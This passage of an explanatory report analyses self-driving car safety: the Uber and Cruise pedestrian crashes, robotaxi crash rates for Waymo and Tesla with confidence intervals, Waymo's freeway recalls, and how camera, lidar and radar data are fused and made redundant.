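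Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the object was reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised system would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own assessment of a scene its engineers had studied closely, so it doesn't show how the new software would have handled an unfamiliar one.

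### Cruise's crash in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise robotaxi that struck a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tracked her well until the collision but failed afterwards. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its owner General Motors, describes the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. A human-driven Nissan hit the woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of the robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

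Exponent, an engineering consultancy that analysed the technical causes, found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi also registered that collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before reaching her, and Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the robotaxi was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

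After the impact, the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. As a result, the car kept driving instead of making an emergency stop, Fox Business reported. The woman survived with injuries.

This resembles the failure of object permanence described earlier, with the robotaxi itself hiding the person. A system that satisfied Papais and colleagues' rule would have kept a record of the woman after losing sight of her. That record would be useful even without an exact position, because the safe response after hitting a pedestrian and losing track of them is to stay still. Lidar and radar on the outside of a car could not have replaced the record, because they can't detect a person through the car's floor.

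Early accounts of the crash also show that an explanation can depend on a complete recording. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. They relied on a 14-second video that ended before the robotaxi pulled over. A 45-second video from the car's cameras showed the dragging, but no one told the staff about it until 6:28 a.m. If the longer recording had been lost, investigators might have concluded that the robotaxi had responded well to a crash caused by someone else.

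Both reports also have limits. Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise had told regulators and left the safety of its cars to engineering experts. Exponent investigated the technical failure, but Cruise released only a redacted version of the analysis. Neither firm was as independent of Cruise as the NTSB was of Uber. Still, the findings were damaging to Cruise, so it is less likely that the firms shaped them to protect their client.

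### From single crashes to crash rates

A detailed investigation can identify which step failed and suggest what would have prevented the crash. The Uber timeline, for example, separates a perception error (the changing classifications) from a prediction error (the discarded positions) and a decision to delay braking. The public records of the Tesla crashes are much less detailed. One sentence about lost or undetected vehicles is not enough to tell whether a detection flickered, a track expired too soon or the network never detected the vehicle.

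An investigation can also rule out perception as the main cause. A Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A count of every crash in which Autopilot was recently engaged could include this one as a system failure.

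To calculate a crash rate, researchers also need to know how far the cars drove in poor visibility while using FSD. The number of Teslas, 3.2 million, can't replace that distance, because some owners rarely use FSD and few miles are driven in thick fog. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, but 0.009 per million if they had driven a billion. NHTSA also chose these crashes because visibility was poor, so they can't show how much more dangerous FSD is in fog than in clear air.

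NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, a parking feature that lets an owner move the car short distances from a phone, found 159 incidents. These made up less than 1 per cent of total use, and NHTSA closed the case, noting that the incidents were minor and happened at low speed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla's remote parking crashes*.

Even when the mileage is known, a single crash gives only a very rough estimate of the crash rate. Cruise said the San Francisco crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. If such injuries happen independently at a constant rate, one in 5 million miles gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. That range is too wide to show whether the robotaxis were safer than human drivers.

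In supervised cars, crash counts also leave out errors that drivers correct. The phantom-braking investigation recorded about 25,900 incidents and no collisions, largely because drivers could press the accelerator and the cars behind were far enough back. If a Tesla stops detecting a car in glare and its driver brakes in time, there may be no public record of the error. A low crash count can result from attentive drivers as well as good perception.

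Public records are also incomplete. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three cases in partly redacted federal filings. The filings can show that a system was reported as engaged, which is a reason to investigate, but not that it caused the crash.

Tesla may already have given NHTSA some of the missing figures. In the July letter, the agency asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether the driver was using FSD, Autopilot, cruise control or no automation. With those figures, NHTSA could calculate an overall crash rate for FSD. To calculate a separate rate for glare or fog, it would also need the number of those miles driven in each condition.

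## Crash rates of camera-only and multi-sensor fleets

US federal rules require robotaxi companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, and calculating a crash rate takes both. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but Tesla doesn't, so outsiders have to estimate how far Tesla's robotaxis have driven.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. The company calculates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate is 82 per cent lower. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,020. With so many crashes, chance has little effect on the result, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.58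 to 0.78.

Waymo's cars had crashes that killed or seriously injured someone at a rate 95 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
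| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The total includes crashes regardless of fault, so it counts those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. A robotaxi can't do much about a distracted driver behind it, but phantom braking would also add to this category, and the totals alone don't show how many crashes each caused.

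### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, except freeways.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes the miles both of them drove, so both vehicles have to be counted. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

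People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the benchmark without the correction would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. The 32 per cent is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Crashes in which an airbag opened provide a check because Waymo makes no such correction for them, and its rate for these was also 82 per cent lower than the human rate.

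Another adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. They then average 2.8 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. Waymo weights the human rates this way, using its own mileage in each small area.

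The mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day or use it to tell whether its cars have a larger or smaller advantage in darkness. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data include driving in snow, because the cities in the analysis get very little.

The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. Judging by insurance claims, the age of the cars explains very little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

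### Peer-reviewed and independent versions

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes but only 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes overall. After 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest figures, the reduction in single-vehicle crashes is slightly larger than the reduction in those intersection collisions.

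The insurers' institute IIHS did its own count, using the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Because 64 is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to the company's own result.

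IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's newer figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The early Austin result is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the first months of any fleet, including Tesla's.

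### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor aboard. By early 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Most involved only property damage. Tesla initially reported one July crash as property damage only, then added in December that it had led to minor injuries and hospitalisation.

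A rough estimate of the distance driven is 800,000 miles, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Fourteen crashes are then compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a long-run average of between 7.65 and 23.5 over the same distance:

800,000 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 34,000 miles per crash

800,000 ÷ 7.65 ≈ 105,000 miles per crash

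The true rate could therefore be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. This range accounts only for chance, not for uncertainty about the mileage. If the cars had driven 600,000 miles, the central figure would fall to 43,000 miles per crash, and at a million miles it would rise to 71,000.

Even the central figure doesn't show that Tesla's cars crash more than people do, because Tesla's 14 crashes include minor contacts that few people would report. The IIHS numbers imply that human drivers have about one police-reportable crash per 250,000 miles, less than a quarter of Tesla's rate. If 22 per cent of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, about three would remain, or one per 260,000 miles, which is close to the human rate. The right share for Tesla is probably higher, because all of its robotaxi crashes happened after the federal reporting rules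 changed. Companies had to log even trivial scrapes (IIHS) until the change, which came after 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). If half of the 14 were reportable, Tesla's rate would be one per 114,000 miles.

Tesla initially redacted its descriptions of the crashes but released 17 of them in May 2026, and in many of those crashes a human driver had rear-ended or sideswiped the robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running*. In the eighteenth crash, another vehicle rear-ended a stopped Model Y. These rear-end collisions are not evidence that the cameras missed something, unless the robotaxi had stopped for no reason.

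Two of the first 14 crashes are better candidates for a perception failure, because in each the robotaxi backed into an object in a parking lot. Ultrasonic sensors, which Tesla removed from its cars, are designed to detect such objects. But a car can also hit an object it has detected, and the public accounts don't establish whether the robotaxis detected these.

### Driverless miles and remote drivers

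By late November 2026, Tesla's total had reached 43 crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counts 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. Tesla began removing the monitors in January, but the first recorded driverless crash was in May, so the first 14 crashes all happened with a monitor aboard. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September.

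| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to early 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |

The intervals overlap too much to tell whether removing the monitors made crashes more or less common. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead treats this as a sign of declining safety, but Tesla was also putting more cars on the road. Electrek counted only 14 driverless Teslas in June.

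Injury crashes would make a fairer comparison with Waymo, since companies have to report all of them. Motorhead mentions one among the driverless crashes, which sent someone to hospital. If it was the only one, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 per million miles, close to Waymo's 0.52 in Austin. But the 95 per cent interval for a single crash in 2 million miles runs from 0.01 to 2.8 per million. The upper end is just below 3.25, the human benchmark Waymo uses for Austin, and one more injury crash would push it above that benchmark. Tesla's driverless record is too short to show whether its robotaxis injure people more often than Waymo's, or even whether they do so less often than human drivers.

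In five of Tesla's crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. Four of those cars had already stopped or couldn't continue by themselves. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. These crashes shouldn't count as perception failures at the moment of impact, although a perception problem may have left the car stuck. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo's remote staff give a car information when it faces an unusual situation.

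### The eight Cybercab crashes

The Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reported that federal records released on 16 November listed eight Cybercab crashes. Only some of these were crashes of a fully autonomous service, although *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described them all that way.

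Four of the crashes happened during driverless taxi work, with the Cybercab moving at no more than about 8 km/h each time, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds with a test driver aboard. They belong in a separate count because the driver may have been steering or failed to intervene.

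The 8 km/h is the Cybercab's own speed, and the other vehicle could have been going faster. But minor contacts are common in robotaxi records. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of the crashes Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Eight crashes don't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. Some of them may also be among Motorhead's 43, so adding the two totals could count some crashes twice.

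### Tesla's safety reports for supervised driving

Tesla has much more mileage from privately owned cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and it bases its boldest safety claims on those miles. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised these claims in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, relying largely on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

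The senators' simplest objection is that Tesla compared two different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag opened. For other cars, it used federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes milder crashes, even though federal airbag figures were available. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a Tesla that crashed as often as other cars would appear twice as safe.

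Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older and often lacks automatic braking. In the insurance study of Waymo, using newer cars for the comparison changed the result by only two percentage points, but that study measured claims instead of airbag crashes, so the effect on Tesla's figures could differ.

Another objection is that Tesla's statistics leave out some crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. Tesla counts a crash against the system only if it was active within the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver takes the wheel and the car hits something eight seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash. However, the 30-second window can include crashes that the driver alone caused.

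The company collects its data automatically over a mobile connection. If a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, data about the crash may never reach the database. The senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

Correcting all of these problems would still leave a crash rate that reflects the driver and the software together. If the software makes one error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 99 per cent of these errors, the cars crash once per million miles. Cars whose software made half as many errors would crash just as often if their drivers relaxed and corrected only 98 per cent.

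The mix of roads also affects the overall crash rate. Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36 per cent of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42 per cent in the October 2026 report. City streets have more crossings and pedestrians than highways, so this shift could raise the crash rate even if the software stayed the same.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate, but their extra sensors don't prevent every dangerous error. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and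 Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no collision occurred.

Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 earlier entries into freeway construction zones. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones marking a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways on 25 June. At least eight more entries followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes a few days after another update (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles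 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall on the same day covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

In the earlier recall filing, Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Neither fault is an error in measuring distance. Lidar can measure the gap between two cones to within centimetres, but the software must also recognise that the cones close the lane. A car that treats them as separate obstacles may drive through the gap.

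Flooded roads caused a similar problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane where the water might be too deep to cross, slow down and still not stop.

None of the freeway entries affects the 82 per cent figure. They caused no injuries, and the benchmark covers only surface streets.

### Why the two records don't isolate the sensors

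Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than lidar and radar, and several of these differences could have a large effect on their crash rates:

- **Maps.** Analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, Quartz (2026) reported. A stored 3D map can improve a camera-only detector too, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from its maps.
- **Routes and speeds.** Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The same fleet could look three times safer just by moving from one city to the other. Speed limits and the time of day matter as well.
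- **Human help.** Monitors sat in Tesla's cars for its first 14 crashes and may have prevented others, and remote employees have driven some of the cars since.
- **Reporting.** Much of Waymo's record dates from before the 2025 rule change, so a comparison of all reported crashes would make Tesla look better than it should.
- **Fleet size.** Waymo has driven more than 130 times as far without a driver as Tesla.

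The two companies also use different software to plan the car's movements. Leaving larger gaps could make up for poor distance estimates, and poor planning could cause a crash even when the lidar data is good.

### Data that would isolate them

In the cleanest experiment, researchers would randomly assign some cars in a fleet to drive without lidar and radar data, while keeping the software, maps and routes the same for all the cars. They would have to retrain the network to work without those sensors, because one trained with lidar may fail badly without it. They would also need to record every human intervention and the miles driven in each condition, such as glare, fog and darkness.

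Such an experiment would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to detect a modest effect on crashes. Suppose cars without lidar had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and lidar cut that by 20 per cent. Each group would have to drive about 530 million miles, nearly twice Waymo's entire record, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If lidar halved the rate, about 73 million miles per group would be enough.

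Perception errors are much more frequent than injuries, so comparing error rates would require far less driving. A company whose cars carry cameras, lidar and radar could replay its recordings through a camera-only network and count the pedestrians the network missed, the tracks it lost and the distances it misjudged. The lidar and radar data would provide an independent check on most of these, though not on objects hidden from every sensor. A simulator in which other road users react to the car could then estimate how many of the errors would have led to a collision. Waymo has the recordings to do this, and Tesla could do something similar with test cars that carry lidar.

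## What lidar and radar add, and the case for doing without them

In a car with cameras, lidar and radar, the software has to merge three descriptions of the same road into one. Lidar and radar can correct the cameras' errors but can also introduce their own, and much depends on how the software combines the data from all three.

### Fusing raw data, features or detections

Software can fuse the sensors' raw data before any detector has run. It projects each lidar point into the camera image and attaches the image information at that position to the point. A point measured at 31 metres can then also be labelled as probably part of a bicycle. Narayanan and colleagues cite PointPainting as an early method of this kind. The projection requires the exact angle between the two sensors. If the camera has turned by half a degree since its last calibration, every point lands about 17 pixels off with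 the 2,000-pixel lens from the earlier examples. A pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 20 pixels wide, so most of the pedestrian's lidar points would be matched to the background.

Most recent research systems fuse learned features. A separate network processes each sensor's data and places its features on a shared overhead map, and another network finds objects on that map. Waymo's system also uses a separate network for each type of sensor and merges the results into a single view, as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). Feature fusion can use evidence that would be too weak from one sensor alone. For example, a faint shape in the image and three lidar points in the same place may together be enough to detect a pedestrian.

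The third option is to run a complete detector for each sensor and merge their detections. Engineers can then test each detector separately, and one can keep working if the other fails. But each detector discards everything below its confidence threshold, so a faint shape in the camera image and three lidar points from the same object may both be gone before the software can compare them.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports nuScenes results for all but the first approach. The camera-only detector had an mAP of 0.550 and the lidar detector 0.655. Merging finished detections gave 0.667, while four feature-fusion networks scored between 0.673 and 0.721. Those networks also differ in other ways, so the stage of fusion explains only part of the gap.

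### Weighting by certainty

Suppose a camera network estimates that the car ahead is 50 metres away, with a standard error of 5 metres, and the radar measures 44 metres with a standard error of 0.5. The usual method weights each reading by one over the square of its error:

d = (50/5² + 44/0.5²) ÷ (1/5² + 1/0.5²) = 178/4.04 ≈ 44.1 metres

The radar gets 99 per cent of the weight, and the combined error is just under 0.5 metres. The camera hardly affects the distance estimate, though the car still needs it to identify the object.

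The two readings are consistent, even though they are 6 metres apart. With these errors, the typical gap between them is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5 metres, and a gap of 6 metres or more would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the camera network gives its error as 1 metre instead of 5. The formula returns 45.2 metres with an error of only 0.45 metres, but that small error is misleading because the two readings are 6 metres apart. With these errors, the typical gap should be 1.1 metres, and a gap of 6 metres would occur by chance less than once in ten million readings. Either one of the error estimates is badly wrong, or the sensors have measured different things. For example, the radar echo might come from a sign above the road at 44 metres while the car is at 50, in which case there is nothing at 45.2 metres.

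The software therefore needs a rule for gaps that are too large to be chance. It could keep both readings as possible objects and slow the car for the nearer one until later frames show whether it is real. If the echo came from a sign, the car will have braked needlessly.

Narayanan and colleagues' MambaFusion network applies the same weighting to learned features in every cell of its overhead map. It predicts each sensor's uncertainty in each cell, then adjusts the weights according to the number of lidar points, the distance and other signs of reliability. Like the simple formula, it can still fail if its camera branch is overconfident.

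### Which sensor wins?

In August 2025, Elon Musk argued that this problem makes extra sensors dangerous. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Electrek. He said the added risk was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo later withdrew from freeways after its cars entered closed lanes, and the company had not blamed earlier entries on conflicting sensors.

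Sensors often disagree. Cao and colleagues ran their camera-only and lidar-only detectors on 187,544 marked objects in nuScenes and recorded which detector found each one.

| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Lorries | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
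| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

The two detectors disagreed about 31 per cent of the objects. Some of these disagreements were errors in judging distance. A detection counted only if it overlapped the marked box by about 30 per cent as seen from above, so a camera detector that recognised a pedestrian but placed them 40 centimetres too far away was scored as having missed them.

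Which detector did better depended heavily on the object. Small objects return few lidar points, and the camera alone found traffic cones nearly six times as often as lorries. Cao and colleagues turned such patterns into rules, trusting the camera if a cone or pedestrian has fewer than five lidar points, and the lidar if a large vehicle is more than 50 metres away and has 5 to 20 points.

That answers only half of Musk's question. The study covers real objects, so it shows which detector is more likely to miss something, but not which is more likely to report something that isn't there. When only one sensor detects an object, the car's software has to allow for both a miss by one sensor and a false detection by the other.

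Fusion networks learn during training how much to trust each sensor. When Cao and colleagues gave four of them a map of each sensor's reliability, TransFusion's mAP rose by 0.013 and BEVFusion's by 0.011. GAFusion, which already adapts its sensor weights to the scene, gained only 0.001, which could be chance. A good network has apparently already learned most of what the map provides, though engineers can't easily inspect its weights before deployment. Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee steadier output, since TransFusion's confidence fluctuated more than that of the best lidar detector in the tests described earlier.

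### The arithmetic of redundancy

The driver-assistance company Mobileye builds two complete models of a car's surroundings, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar, rather than merging all the sensor data into a single model. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone, another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and the company's plan to combine the two systems in a production car. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), chief executive Amnon Shashua compared having both systems to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

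If each system misses one object in 10,000, and the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

But suppose that 1 per cent of the misses have a cause that affects both systems, such as a parked van that hides a child from every sensor. Those shared misses alone occur at a rate of

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

The combined system then misses objects a hundred times as often as first calculated, and shared causes account for 99 per cent of those misses, so reducing either sensor's independent failures would hardly help.

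Cao and colleagues' figures can be used to check how independently two real detectors miss objects. The table compares how often both missed the same object with how often that would happen if their misses were independent.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
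| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The misses coincided more often than chance would predict at every distance, probably in large part because of occlusion. These detectors use little evidence about each object, so they miss far more than a production system should. The table therefore can't show what share of a real car's misses have a common cause, but it does give good reason not to assume that the share is zero.

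Other shared causes arise in the software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed frames that corrupt the data before fusion, and calibration errors that shift objects while every sensor still appears to be working. Neural networks may also make similar mistakes because of how engineers train them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that we can't assume different vision networks make independent errors, even when the networks use different data, though its experiments didn't directly compare cameras with lidar or radar.

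### Misses against false alarms

Two sensors reduce misses only if the car brakes when either one reports an obstacle. That also makes it brake for both sensors' false alarms. Suppose each sensor misses one real obstacle in 10,000 and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 situations where the road is clear. With independent errors, the results are:

| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
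|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, either reports it | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two sensors, both report it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three sensors, at least two report it | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

With two sensors, engineers have to choose between reducing false alarms and reducing missed objects. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it built in the one-second braking delay that contributed to the Tempe crash. A third sensor makes it possible to reduce both kinds of error at once.

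Mobileye used a majority vote of this type in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Let p be the most often that any one of three subsystems makes a dangerous miss, and assume the same limit for dangerous false alarms. Let c be the factor by which two subsystems' joint errors can exceed the rate for independent errors. The vote fails only if at least two subsystems are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of a miss is at most 3cp². Adding false alarms gives a total of at most

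6cp²

If p is one in 100,000 per hour and c is 1, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the paper's target of less than one dangerous error in a billion hours. The main advantage is that testing becomes feasible. About 100,000 hours of driving could be enough to check each subsystem, whereas proving such a low rate directly would take more than a billion hours.

The weak point is c. In the example with 1 per cent shared causes, c was 100. That would make the error rate 60 times higher than the target, and the shorter tests wouldn't reveal it, because a given pair of subsystems would fail together only about once in 100 million hours. Independence therefore has to be argued from how the sensors work. The paper argues that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes lidar report false ones, and that radar handles bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects. This argument is reasonable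 for weather, but it doesn't help with hidden objects or faults in shared software.

A majority vote also needs a yes-or-no question. If three systems propose going left, right and straight on, there is no majority. For such cases, Mobileye has one system propose a path and a second system check it. If the second system rejects the path, the car follows a third system's plan. For a simple braking decision, this method gives the same result as a majority vote.

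Mobileye accepts part of Tesla's argument, since one of the two subsystems in its design has to be able to drive with cameras alone. The other subsystem uses radar and lidar, which can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it is a better backup for obstacles than for signals.

### Why Tesla removed its radar

Tesla's engineers and executives have made several arguments for using cameras alone. In 2021, Karpathy argued against radar, saying that Tesla's vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise". TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports the remark but gives no test results to support the figure.

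The claim is plausible for the radars of the time. If a sensor's errors are estimated correctly, adding it to a weighted average can't make the result worse on average, because a poor sensor gets little weight. But older radars often couldn't tell an overhead sign from a stopped car, so software would either brake for signs or ignore such echoes and risk missing a stopped car.

Musk made a narrower claim in private than in public. In messages to Electrek's editor, which Electrek later published, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said no such radar existed, and that the car would be less safe with ordinary radar than with cameras alone.

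Some Tesla engineers disagreed with removing radar. The Washington Post reported that they asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of it, and that Musk overruled them, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Nearly a dozen people, including former employees, test drivers and safety officials, described an increase in crashes and near misses afterwards. Their accounts are evidence that the change caused problems at first, but without crash counts and mileage they can't show how large the increase was or how long it lasted.

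### The wider case for cameras alone

Karpathy, who has since left Tesla, later gave reasons that have little to do with radar's accuracy. According to 4brad's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, he argued that each extra sensor adds cost, supply-chain risk and software to maintain. Parts change or become unavailable, and fusion works only if every sensor stays calibrated. He considers a large data-gathering fleet more valuable than additional sensors. Nearly everyone agrees that a self-driving car needs vision, and if vision is also sufficient, the other sensors are not worth adding.

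Tesla's large fleet was a clear argument for cameras in 2021. IEEE Spectrum described how Tesla could put cheap cameras in every car it sold, perhaps 500,000 a year, and collect video from all of them, while its competitors had a few expensive cars driven by employees. Karpathy said that Tesla had trained its network on more than 1.5 petabytes of video before dropping radar. Waymo now has far more driving data than it did then, so the gap has probably narrowed. Cheap cameras still help with rare events, because they make a larger fleet possible, and a larger fleet encounters more of these events.

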